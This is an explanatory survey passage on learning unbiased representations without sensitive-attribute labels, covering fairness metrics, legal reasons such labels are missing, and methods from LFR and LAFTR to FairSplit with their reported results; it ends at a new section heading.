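# Unsupervised learning of unbiased representations without fairness labels

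## Dataset bias, sensitive attributes and missing labels

In many training sets, some property that is irrelevant to the task, such as a person's gender or the background of a photograph, is correlated with the right answer. A model trained on such data tends to use the property as a shortcut. Much of the work on unsupervised learning of unbiased representations descends from fair representation learning, which usually removes the shortcut by labelling the property in every example and penalising the model during training for depending on it. Unsupervised methods try to get the same result without labels for the property. The word "unsupervised" is slightly misleading, because most of these methods still need labels for the task itself.

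### Blond hair in CelebA

CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as blond hair, eyeglasses and smiling. In *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, Seo, Lee and Han (2021) trained an ordinary image network on CelebA to recognise blond hair. The network classified 95.70% of the images correctly. They then split the images into blond women, blond men, other women and other men, and computed the accuracy in each group. The four accuracies averaged 80.42%, and the lowest was 41.02%.

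Blond men are the group that the network classifies poorly. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so being male is strong evidence against being blond, and the network learns to use it. The resulting errors barely lower overall accuracy because blond men are rare. If a group makes up 1% of the images, a 60% error rate on that group lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

Some notation makes this precise. An **encoder** is the part of a network that turns an input $x$, here a photograph, into a vector of numbers $z$, the **representation**. A last, usually simple, layer turns $z$ into a prediction $\hat{y}$. The **task label** $y$ records the right answer (blond or not). A **bias attribute** $b$ is any property that accompanies $y$ in the training data without being what the task is about. A **group** $g$ is the set of examples that share one value of $y$ and one value of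 $b$. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ test examples and the model reaches accuracy $A_g$ in it, then

$$\text{overall}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}A_g,\qquad \text{unbiased}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g A_g,\qquad \text{worst-group}=\min_g A_g,$$

where $|G|$ is the number of groups. **Unbiased accuracy** gives the few blond men as much weight as the many dark-haired ones, and **worst-group accuracy** ignores every group except the one where the model does worst.

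Examples are **bias-aligned** when the bias attribute predicts the correct label and **bias-conflicting** when it predicts a wrong one. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit mostly appears in one colour, 95% of images are bias-aligned, so a network can do well by using colour instead of shape. In CelebA, blond women and non-blond men are bias-aligned, while non-blond women and blond men are bias-conflicting. Blond men are the harder of the two bias-conflicting groups because CelebA gives the network few of them to learn from, but many non-blond women.

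Other attributes show the same problem as hair colour. Seo and colleagues kept gender as the bias attribute and considered the other 39 CelebA attributes as targets, excluding seven for which some group had fewer than ten test images. For 26 of the remaining 32, the ordinary network's unbiased accuracy was more than five percentage points below its overall accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy was 2.72% for necklaces, compared with 88.49% for smiling, which is only weakly related to gender in these photographs.

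### Even accuracy and absent information

Gender is a bias attribute in this example, and it is also a **sensitive attribute**, a property of a person on which predictions should not depend. The two notions overlap without coinciding. The water behind a seabird is a bias attribute that nobody needs protection for, and a sensitive attribute deserves attention even where it is unrelated to the task label. Researchers who start from sensitive attributes mostly use other measures than worst-group accuracy. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey, describe several of them. **Demographic parity** requires that the model give each prediction equally often for every value of the sensitive attribute $s$:

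$$P(\hat{y}=1\mid s=0)=P(\hat{y}=1\mid s=1).$$

**Equalized odds** asks for the same equality separately among people whose true answer is yes and among people whose true answer is no:

$$P(\hat{y}=1\mid y,\,s=0)=P(\hat{y}=1\mid y,\,s=1)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for $y=1$, so qualified people should have the same chance of a favourable decision regardless of their group. **Leakage** concerns the representation, not the predictions. Researchers measure it by training a separate classifier, often called a probe, to recover $s$ from $z$ and checking how much more accurate it is than guessing.

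The literature tends to mix two aims, accuracy that holds up in every group and a representation that carries no information about the attribute. A classifier for blond hair can achieve either aim without the other. Suppose it labels every photograph correctly. Its worst-group accuracy is 100% and it satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity because more women than men in the data are blond. Its predictions also carry information about gender, since a person labelled blond is probably a woman. Now suppose the encoder maps every photograph to the same vector and the last layer always predicts "not blond". The representation then carries no information about gender, and both demographic parity and equalized odds hold, but unbiased accuracy is 50% and worst-group accuracy is zero.

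Accuracy can be even across genders while $z$ still contains gender, because only the last layer has to ignore it. This is harmless as long as $z$ is used only for that task, but if another team reuses the encoder for a different task, the new last layer can use gender in its predictions.

Islam, Chen and Cai, in *Fairness without Demographics through Shared Latent Space-Based Debiasing*, tested several well-known methods that aim to raise accuracy for the worst-off group without using demographic labels. These methods often failed demographic parity and the "80% rule" of US employment regulation, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. They therefore prefer parity, arguing that it also catches prejudice already present in the recorded outcomes.

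Whether that argument holds for a task depends mostly on whether one trusts the task label. A hair-colour label describes something visible in the photograph, so it would be unreasonable to demand demographic parity, which would require the model to call the same proportion of men and women blond. A label such as "this applicant was hired" records a past decision, and a model that predicts it equally accurately for every group also reproduces any prejudice in that decision. Worst-group accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence about leakage or parity, and vice versa.

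### Why leaving the attribute out does not suffice

The simplest remedy would be to withhold the attribute from the model. This is hardly possible with photographs, since the face is the input. In tabular data one can delete the column, a policy called fairness through unawareness, but this fails because other columns are correlated with the deleted one, as ZIP codes are with race in the United States. Most of the evidence for this comes from models trained to predict a label. One might hope that a representation learned without labels would be more neutral, since there is no label for gender or age to help predict.

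Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, tested that hope. Their tool, SOMtime, builds on the self-organizing map, an old technique for laying out data on a grid. The map is a square lattice of $K\times K$ units, and each unit $j$ holds a prototype $w_j$, a vector with one entry per column of the data. For each person $x_i$ the algorithm finds the unit $j^*$ with the nearest prototype, then pulls that prototype and those of its neighbours on the lattice towards the person:

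$$w_j \leftarrow w_j+\alpha\,h(j,j^*)\,(x_i-w_j).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and $h$ shrinks with the distance between $j$ and $j^*$ on the lattice. After training, neighbouring units represent similar people. SOMtime then gives each person three coordinates: the row and column of the nearest unit, and the remaining distance $\lVert x_i-w_{j^*}\rVert$, which measures how badly the map fits that person. Bingham and colleagues chose this third coordinate in advance and checked how well it ranks people by the attribute they had withheld. Their main measure was the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

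The experiments used two datasets. The first consisted of answers to 22 World Values Survey questions on ethics and morals, from between 1,528 and 4,018 people in each of five countries, with age withheld. The second consisted of US census records from the mid-1990s, with age, income and capital gains withheld. Every census column whose correlation with a withheld attribute exceeded 0.3 was also removed, so that no obvious stand-in remained. This left 25 of the 40 columns and, after incomplete records were dropped, 27,024 people.

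Age could still be recovered, with correlations in the survey data ranging from 0.52 in the United States to 0.85 in Canada. In the census data, the correlation was 0.83 for age, 0.69 for income and 0.43 for capital gains. Five standard ways of compressing data, including principal component analysis (PCA) and autoencoders (networks that pass their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it), reached at most 0.44, even when Bingham and colleagues searched for the most revealing linear combination of coordinates. For capital gains, an autoencoder came close, at 0.40.

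Bingham and colleagues call this pattern structured leakage: the attribute lies along a single direction of the representation, where anything built on top will run into it, and no elaborate probe has to dig it out. They also work out a consequence. Let $\zeta$ be a person's position along that direction, with standard deviation $\sigma_\zeta$, and let $s$ be a yes-or-no attribute that a share $p$ of people have. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average positions of people with and without the attribute, the covariance of $\zeta$ and $s$ is $p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, and the variance of $s$ is $p(1-p)$. Putting both into the definition of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation $r$ gives

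$$|\mu_1-\mu_0|=\frac{|r|\,\sigma_\zeta}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

When the two groups are equally large and $r=0.8$, their averages lie 1.6 standard deviations apart. Anyone who later splits people along this direction will get segments with very different shares of each group, and will violate demographic parity without having seen the attribute.

The headline correlation of 0.85 with age probably deserves less weight than the abstract suggests. PCA that keeps all 22 dimensions of the 22-question survey only rotates the answers, so its 0.44 for Canada is also about the best that a linear regression trained on the ages could do from the raw answers. An unsupervised map that reaches 0.85 with one coordinate has either found a strongly nonlinear pattern or picked up something peculiar to the procedure. By the paper's formula, the Canadian map has roughly 195,000 units for 4,018 people, which makes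 "distance to the nearest prototype" an odd quantity. A replication with a nonlinear probe on the raw answers would resolve much of this doubt. The more modest conclusion, that an unsupervised representation can carry information about age, doesn't depend on the 0.85. No single Canadian answer correlated with age above 0.35, yet plain PCA, which doesn't use age, still reached 0.44. The study covers only tabular data and attributes with a natural order, such as age and income; race and gender would need other measures.

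### Why the labels are missing

If deleting the sensitive attribute doesn't remove its influence, a developer has to counteract that influence. The straightforward methods for doing this require each person's group membership, which is often unknown.

Papers most often cite the law as the reason sensitive labels are missing, and they tend to state it too broadly. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless one of several exceptions applies. The *Article 4a* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the list: race or ethnicity, political, religious and philosophical convictions, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, so a European company cannot cite Article 9 as the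 reason it has no gender labels. Both are still personal data and subject to the GDPR's ordinary rules.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contained an exception, Article 10(5), that let providers of high-risk AI systems process data in the listed categories to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a wider Article 4a. The exception now also covers organisations that only use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must still be strictly necessary, the data may not pass to other parties, and the organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The article does not require organisations that only use AI systems, or providers of systems outside the high-risk class, to look for bias.

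The exception applies only if an organisation cannot effectively find and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. A developer who could remove the bias just as well with an unsupervised method, without the sensitive labels, would therefore arguably have no right to process them, so how well these methods work has some legal relevance.

The GDPR itself may change next. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on a separate proposal to amend it. That position is only a mandate for negotiations. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

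Credit is the standard example in the United States. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, but lenders must not discriminate on those grounds. Islam and colleagues call this a paradox. Mortgages are a large exception, because mortgage lenders report demographic data that the public can download. A comparable scheme for small-business loans has a compliance date of 1 January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026).

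The other half of the paradox has weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2026) issued a rule, effective 21 July, that amends Regulation B on disparate impact (practices that hurt one group more than another without any intent), discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The rule does not cover the general limit on asking for demographics. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) reports that the Bureau now holds that the Act does not cover unintended disparities, while the mortgage disclosure law, the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged. A lender outside housing therefore still works without the labels, and has one less federal reason to worry about disparities they would reveal.

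Even where the law allows sensitive attributes to be collected, people may decline to disclose them. Wang and colleagues mention survey respondents who leave gender blank in health surveys because it seems irrelevant or private, and job applicants who hide it in fields dominated by the opposite sex. They also report that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta. The missing data are unlikely to be random, because people have more reason to withhold an attribute if they could face discrimination for it.

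Organisations have their own reasons for not collecting sensitive attributes. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the US civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2024) warns that careless collection can misrepresent people's identities and expose marginalised communities to more surveillance and, at worst, human rights abuses. Bogen doesn't accept these risks as an excuse for inaction, since too much deference to privacy also hinders work against discrimination, and describes ways to measure disparities without new personal data. Labelling is also expensive for large image collections, because even a team that knows exactly which attribute causes trouble has to label every training example with it.

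The last reason for missing labels is that nobody can label a bias that nobody has thought of. It is also the hardest to fix with legislation or money. A team building a necklace detector, for example, has no particular reason to suspect gender bias. Even a well-intentioned team may label the wrong attribute. Wang and colleagues point to *Gender Shades*, a well-known audit of facial analysis software that recorded skin type instead of race, because racial categories vary across times and places and cover very different appearances. For software that detects abusive language, a speaker's dialect may matter more than any official demographic category. The strongest argument for unsupervised methods is that they don't require anyone to name the attribute beforehand. But Islam and colleagues warn that a method that finds its own groups may end up protecting people by race when the developer was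 worried about gender.

### Degrees of supervision

*A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) separates cases where demographic information is limited or noisy from cases where it is entirely unobserved. This distinction is useful but too coarse for comparing methods, because attribute labels can influence a model even when they aren't used in training. Developers normally hold back part of their data, the validation set, to choose settings such as the length of training. If that set has attribute labels, they can choose the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy, which can change the results considerably.

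Some methods called "fairness without demographics" still use attribute labels, either from another dataset or for a small part of the training data. The main method of Islam and colleagues learns to predict the attribute using a different dataset that records it, and a variant uses true labels for about 1% of the training examples. Nearly every study, however its method is described, also needs attribute labels for its test data, because accuracy can't be measured for each group without them. The table does not count these test labels.

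| Setting | Task labels | Attribute labels in training | Attribute labels in validation | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Balance the groups, or penalise dependence on the attribute directly |
| Partly supervised | Yes | Few, noisy, or from another dataset | Sometimes | Train a model to guess the attribute, then treat the guesses as labels |
| Unsupervised in training only | Yes | No | Yes | Infer groups from the data, and choose settings by worst-group accuracy |
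| Unsupervised in training and validation | Yes | No | No | Infer groups from the data, and fix the settings without seeing any true group |
| No task labels either | No | No | No | Learn the representation from the structure of the inputs alone |

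## Fair representation learning when sensitive labels are available

When every training example has a sensitive label $s$, a developer can measure how much the representations of two groups differ and add that difference to the training loss. Researchers have built many methods on this idea since 2013. The methods differ in where they use $s$ in the computation, and an unsupervised method has to replace $s$ in those places.

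### Matching the groups' statistics

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, had two parties in mind: an impartial one that builds the representation, and a vendor that trains a classifier on it and cares only about accuracy. Their method, LFR, describes each person by closeness to $K$ prototypes $v_1,\dots,v_K$, which are points in the same space as the data. Person $x_n$ belongs to prototype $k$ with probability

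$$M_{nk}=\frac{\exp(-d(x_n,v_k))}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d(x_n,v_j))},$$

where $d$ is a distance. The representation is the list of these $K$ probabilities. Training moves the prototypes so as to minimise

$$A_z\sum_k\left|\bar M_k^{(1)}-\bar M_k^{(0)}\right|+A_x\sum_n\Big\|x_n-\sum_k M_{nk}v_k\Big\|^2+A_y\sum_n\ell\Big(y_n,\sum_k M_{nk}w_k\Big).$$

Here $\bar M_k^{(1)}$ and $\bar M_k^{(0)}$ are the average probabilities of prototype $k$ among people with $s=1$ and $s=0$, $w_k$ is the prediction attached to prototype $k$, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy classification loss. The weights $A$ balance the three terms. The second term preserves information about the person, and the third keeps the predictions accurate. The label $s$ appears only in the first term, where it determines which average a person counts towards.

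The prediction for person $n$ is $\sum_k M_{nk}w_k$, and its average over a group is $\sum_k \bar M_k w_k$. If the first term is zero, this average is the same for both groups. But equal average scores do not guarantee equal acceptance rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of the other group scores 0.3 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of the first group and only half of the second.

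Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on Adult, a set of 45,222 US census records. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and $s$ is gender. On the test data, the probability of belonging to any one prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. They then reused the representation to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with a predictor trained on the raw data, and the gap between men's and women's average predictions was more than 97% smaller.

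A refinement of LFR weights the input features differently for each group when computing $d$, so sports results, for example, can count for more in one community and economics grades in another. The encoder then needs $s$ for every new person as well as for the training set.

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, compare more than averages. A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over $z$, and whose training pulls that distribution towards a fixed prior. In the fair version the decoder receives $s$ as a separate input. It can then reconstruct $x$ without finding $s$ in $z$, and a prior that is the same for both groups discourages $z$ from carrying it. Some of it remains if $s$ is correlated with the task label, as *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) explains. Louizos and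 colleagues therefore add a penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i=0}\varphi(z_i)-\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i:\,s_i=1}\varphi(z_i)\Big\|^2.$$

The function $\varphi$ turns $z$ into a list of statistics, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the sizes of the groups. With $\varphi(z)=z$, the penalty compares only the means. With a suitable kernel, which computes with infinitely many statistics at once, the penalty is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The network takes the label as an input, and the label also determines which of the two sums each example belongs to.

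### Training against a classifier that predicts the label

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, replace the fixed list of statistics with an adversary, a second network $h$ that learns to predict $s$ from $z$. Their method, LAFTR, trains an encoder $f$, a classifier $g$ and a decoder $k$ together:

$$\min_{f,g,k}\ \max_{h}\ \ \alpha L_{\text{task}}(g(z),y)+\beta L_{\text{rec}}(k(z,s),x)+\gamma L_{\text{adv}}(h),$$

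$$L_{\text{adv}}(h)=1-\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i=0}|h(z_i)-0|-\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i:\,s_i=1}|h(z_i)-1|.$$

The adversary's score $L_{\text{adv}}$ is 1 if it predicts $s$ correctly for everyone and 0 if it predicts the same value for everyone. Training alternates between updating $f$, $g$ and $k$ to lower the total and updating $h$ to raise it. Madras and colleagues average within each group because the cross-entropy loss of earlier adversarial methods can be a misleading objective for the adversary when one group is much larger than the other. To aim for equalized odds instead of demographic parity, they also give the adversary $y$ as input and average over the four combinations of $s$ and $y$.

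The score of the best possible adversary also yields the guarantee that motivates the whole field. The total variation distance between the two groups' representations is the largest difference in probability that any set $A$ of representations can have:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\sup_A\big|P(z\in A\mid s=0)-P(z\in A\mid s=1)\big|.$$

Take any yes-or-no classifier built on $z$, and let $A_g$ be the set of representations for which its output is yes. Its demographic parity gap is

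$$\big|P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)\big|=\big|P(z\in A_g\mid s=0)-P(z\in A_g\mid s=1)\big|\le \mathrm{TV},$$

because $A_g$ is one of the sets over which TV takes the maximum. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier or its task, so the bound also covers a vendor who sets out to discriminate. If $z$ and $s$ are independent, TV is zero and every classifier on $z$ satisfies parity. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *FairNVT*, start from this special case, but note that exact independence is hard to verify, which is why researchers measure leakage instead.

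Leakage is closely related to TV, which is the maximum of $L_{\text{adv}}(h)=P(h=1\mid s=1)-P(h=1\mid s=0)$ over adversaries $h$ with yes-or-no outputs. If the best adversary has balanced accuracy $a$, the average of its accuracies in the two groups, then $\mathrm{TV}=2a-1$. So if a probe recovers gender with a balanced accuracy of 75%, some classifier on the same representation has a parity gap of at least 0.5. The guarantee, however, needs an upper limit on TV, and a trained adversary's failure doesn't provide one because a better adversary might succeed.

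Madras and colleagues tested what happens when a different party reuses the encoder. The data were insurance claims and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, and $s$ recorded whether a patient was older than 70. They trained the encoder against an equalized-odds adversary, froze it, and trained ordinary classifiers on its output to predict ten kinds of insurance claim that the encoder's training had not used. On average, the equalized-odds gap was about 20% smaller than for classifiers trained on the raw data. An encoder trained with a fairness penalty only on its predictions did no better than one trained without a fairness penalty. This is good evidence for constraining $z$ as well as $\hat y$, although a 20% reduction is far from the theoretical ideal. In these experiments the encoder took both $s$ and $x$ as input, so anyone using it would need to know each new patient's age group.

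### The cost in accuracy

Parity has a price whenever the true answer is more common in one group than in the other. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on it. Let $\pi_s=P(y=1\mid s)$ be the base rate in group $s$, and let $q_s=P(\hat y=1\mid s)$ be the rate at which the classifier predicts yes. The two rates can differ only through people whom the classifier gets wrong, so the error rate in the group is at least $|q_s-\pi_s|$. Adding the two groups and using the triangle inequality gives

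$$\text{err}_0+\text{err}_1\ \ge\ |q_0-\pi_0|+|q_1-\pi_1|\ \ge\ |\pi_0-\pi_1|-|q_0-q_1|.$$

Under exact parity the last term is zero, so with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.3. For example, if each group has 100 people, 60 in the first and 30 in the second deserve to be accepted. A classifier that accepts 45 from each group must reject at least 15 deserving people in the first and accept at least 15 undeserving people in the second. Changing the common acceptance rate only moves errors from one group to the other. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states that at least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the base-rate difference.

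Since the parity gap is at most TV, the two results combine into $\text{err}_0+\text{err}_1\ge|\pi_0-\pi_1|-\mathrm{TV}$. The less a representation reveals about $s$, the higher this lower bound on the error of any classifier that uses it. The derivation does not depend on how the encoder removes $s$, so the same bound would apply to supervised and unsupervised methods that removed $s$ completely.

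Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, measured how much accuracy their own supervised method lost by enforcing fairness. The task was to recognise smiles in CelebA with gender as $s$, and they resampled the photographs so that only the difference in base rates changed. They measured accuracy by average precision, which reflects how well a model ranks the true cases above the others. The method lost 0.9 points of average precision when the base rates differed by 5 percentage points, and 6.7 points when they differed by 45. The bound is also consistent with cases where fairness doesn't reduce accuracy. When an ordinary classifier exaggerates a real correlation, its parity gap exceeds the base-rate difference, and a developer can shrink the gap to that difference before the bound has any effect.

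These errors matter only as far as one trusts the recorded labels. Someone who trusts them can aim for equalized odds or for accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in both groups. Neither criterion rules out a perfect classifier. Zhao and Gordon also show that a representation that hides $s$ leads to accuracy parity if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar.

### Labels that sort examples

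Much of the work on bias attributes, as opposed to sensitive ones, aims for accuracy in every group and makes no demand for parity. Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, describe one such method, EnD, before extending it to pseudo-labels. EnD adds a term to the task loss for every example $i$ in a minibatch, the small random sample that a network processes in one training step:

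$$R_i=\frac{\alpha}{|B(i)|}\sum_{a\in B(i)}z_i\cdot z_a-\frac{\beta}{|J(i)|}\sum_{j\in J(i)}z_i\cdot z_j.$$

The set $B(i)$ contains the other examples with the same bias attribute $b$, and $J(i)$ contains those with the same task label but a different $b$. All representations have length 1, so the product $z_i\cdot z_a$ is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising $R_i$ pushes apart examples that share a bias value and pulls together examples that share only the task label. In the blond-hair task, this moves a blond woman's representation away from other women's and towards blond men's.

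EnD uses the bias label only to pick the pairs, so it is easy to adapt to any other rule that says which examples share a bias value. But the formula has two weaknesses. The first sum includes other blond women, so the task loss has to counteract it to keep the class together. The second sum needs bias-conflicting examples in the same minibatch. If blond men make up 1% of the images and a minibatch has 100, about 37% of minibatches contain no blond men, and blond women then have nothing to be pulled towards. EnD also has no counterpart to the total variation bound, because small products between pairs do not imply that two distributions coincide.

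Group DRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, leaves the representation alone. The letters stand for distributionally robust optimisation, and Barbano and colleagues list it among the methods that need bias labels. It changes the quantity that training minimises from the average loss to the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\hat y_i,y_i)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\hat y_i,y_i),$$

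where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the best way to maximise a weighted average is to put all the weight on the largest entry. The right-hand side suggests how to train: raise the weights of groups with a high loss, then update the network on the reweighted examples, and repeat. The label $b$ assigns each training example to a group and has no other role.

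This objective matches worst-group accuracy more directly than any penalty on $z$. It is also the easiest of these methods to imitate without sensitive labels, since a guess about which examples are hard can replace the group labels. But a large network can fit all its training examples, including those from rare groups. Every group's loss is then close to zero and the maximum carries no information, so the developer has to regularise the network or stop training early. Group DRO also does nothing to prevent leakage.

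### Guarantees that hold on new data

LAFTR's guarantee assumes the best possible adversary and unlimited data. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the assumption of unlimited data. The user of its method, FRG, chooses a limit $\varepsilon$ for the parity gap and a probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. FRG then has three steps.

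1. It sets aside part of the training data and trains a variational autoencoder on the rest, under the constraint that the estimated gap stays below $\varepsilon$.
2. It trains a fresh adversary to predict $s$ from the resulting representations.
3. It runs that adversary on the data set aside and computes a confidence interval for the adversary's own parity gap. If the whole interval lies within $\varepsilon$, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

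It does not try again after a failure, because repeated tests on the same data would eventually pass an unfair encoder by luck.

Luo and colleagues trained FRG and six earlier methods 20 times each on three datasets, with $\delta=0.1$ and, on Adult, limits between 0.04 and 0.16. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. LAFTR and three other methods often exceeded the limit on test data even when their settings had met it on validation data, and did so more often when the new task was to predict $s$ itself. FARE, an earlier method with certificates, also stayed within the limits, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than $\varepsilon$.

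Twenty runs are few for testing a claim about a 10% failure rate, since even a method with no failures in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to about 14%. The first assumption also remains, because FRG bounds the gap of the adversary it has trained, and a stronger classifier might find a larger one. Still, the separate test is an improvement. An audit of this kind needs true labels, even though a developer may be able to train without them. A rough calculation with the normal approximation gives about 850 labelled people per group to certify a limit of 0.04 with $\delta=0.1$, assuming that the adversary is right half the time and that the true gap is zero.

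### Erasing or separating the attribute

Two methods from late 2026 change the representation instead of relying on an adversary. One of them, *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, November 2026), inserts a block between the encoder and the last layers. The block first computes $M$ cosines of random combinations of the entries of $z$, so that linear operations can act on nonlinear patterns in $z$. It then uses the sensitive labels to keep a running average of these $M$ numbers for each group, finds the directions along which the group averages differ, and projects them out. The projection is fixed after training, so new people need no label.

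KINDER works with many kinds of network, and the results are mostly good. On hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, a combined measure of racial disparities fell from 23.2 to 15.4 while accuracy stayed at 92%. On Bias in Bios, where a model predicts occupations from short biographies, the largest gender gap in recall for any occupation fell from 47.3 to 41.5 points and accuracy rose by one point. But in a regression task on MIMIC-IV, the average error in the worst intersection of race, gender and age rose from 5.55 to 7.01. When a newly fitted linear classifier replaced the last layers trained alongside the block, accuracy on the hospital records dropped to 80.6% and most of the reduction in racial disparities disappeared.

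KINDER's projection equalises only the statistics that the user chose to average. The resulting representation is fully independent of $s$ only if those statistics capture every difference between the groups, or if the data fit a restrictive model in which each group is a linear transformation, plus a shift, of the same hidden variable. Mogharabin and colleagues describe their guarantee as independent of any particular classifier, but this is true in a narrower sense than it sounds. With two groups and simple averages, KINDER removes one direction out of $M$, and a flexible classifier can probably still recover $s$ from the others, for the same reason that matching averages in LFR does not equalise decisions.

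FairSplit, which Shkabrii and colleagues published in October 2026, divides the entries of $z$ into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which holds the sensitive information and is withheld from the classifier. For each entry $j$, the method computes the variation $V_j^{(y)}$ around the averages of the task classes and the variation $V_j^{(s)}$ around the averages of the sensitive groups. Entry $j$ goes to the Fair Space if $V_j^{(y)}<V_j^{(s)}$, which means it follows the task more closely than the attribute. Training also lowers the statistical dependence between the Fair Space and $s$ and raises it for the Sensitive Space. The method measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which with suitable kernels is zero only for independent variables. FairNVT makes a similar split but adds random noise to the sensitive part instead of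 withholding it.

On CelebA, with "attractive" as the target and gender as $s$, FairSplit reduced the parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 percentage points, while average precision fell from 84.5 to 80.4. The two groups' base rates differ by 40 points, so by Zhao and Gordon's bound their error rates must sum to at least 21.7 points at the reduced parity gap. This loss of accuracy matters little here because the label records someone's opinion of a face.

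Shkabrii and colleagues also froze their trained models and fitted two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to recover $s$ from the classifier's input. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and attribute | Guessing | Linear probe, ordinary model | Linear probe, FairSplit | Network probe, ordinary model | Network probe, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
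| Adult, gender | 50 | 71.7 | 60.5 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| UTKFace, race in three groups | 33 | 69.4 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 60.6 |
| COMPAS, gender and age in four groups | 25 | 45.1 | 25.3 | 48.5 | 35.2 |
| CelebA, gender | 50 | 85.7 | 88.2 | not reported | 94.5 |

On the first three datasets, FairSplit hides much of the attribute from a linear probe, but on Adult it hides almost nothing from a neural network. On CelebA, gender is at least as easy to recover from the Fair Space as from the ordinary model, even though the classifier's parity gap fell by almost two thirds. Since $\mathrm{TV}=2a-1$, a probe accuracy of 94.5% means someone could build a classifier on this Fair Space with a parity gap of at least 89 points. The paper's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers linear classifiers and grows looser with the size of their weights.

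The method does help when the representation is reused in good faith. Using features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, Shkabrii and colleagues learned a Fair Space for recognising high cheekbones, then trained a new linear layer on it to recognise young people. The parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for the ordinary model. The name "Fair Space" is therefore reasonable when an indifferent vendor reuses the representation, but misleading if the aim is to keep gender secret.

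### Missing labels and wrong labels

Shkabrii and colleagues also corrupted the gender labels in CelebA while keeping every other setting the same. This experiment is directly relevant to methods that guess the labels.

| Gender labels in training | Parity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All correct | 18.3 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 |
| 70% missing | 46.5 |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 |
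| Randomly shuffled | 53.4 |
| Ordinary model, no labels used | 52.8 |

Having 10% of the labels wrong did as much damage as having 30% missing, and having 30% wrong removed the entire benefit. At least for FairSplit, a developer with a few reliable labels should be cautious about guessing the rest.

Part of the collapse may come from the fixed settings. If each label flips at random with probability $p$, its covariance with any feature of $z$ is multiplied by $1-2p$. HSIC is a squared covariance, so the penalty is multiplied by $(1-2p)^2$, which is 0.64 when 10% of labels are wrong and 0.16 when 30% are. At 30%, a larger penalty weight might have restored some of the gain. To calculate that weight, a developer would need to know how often the guessed labels are wrong, and estimating that takes some true labels.

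## Resampling and separating hidden factors with variational autoencoders

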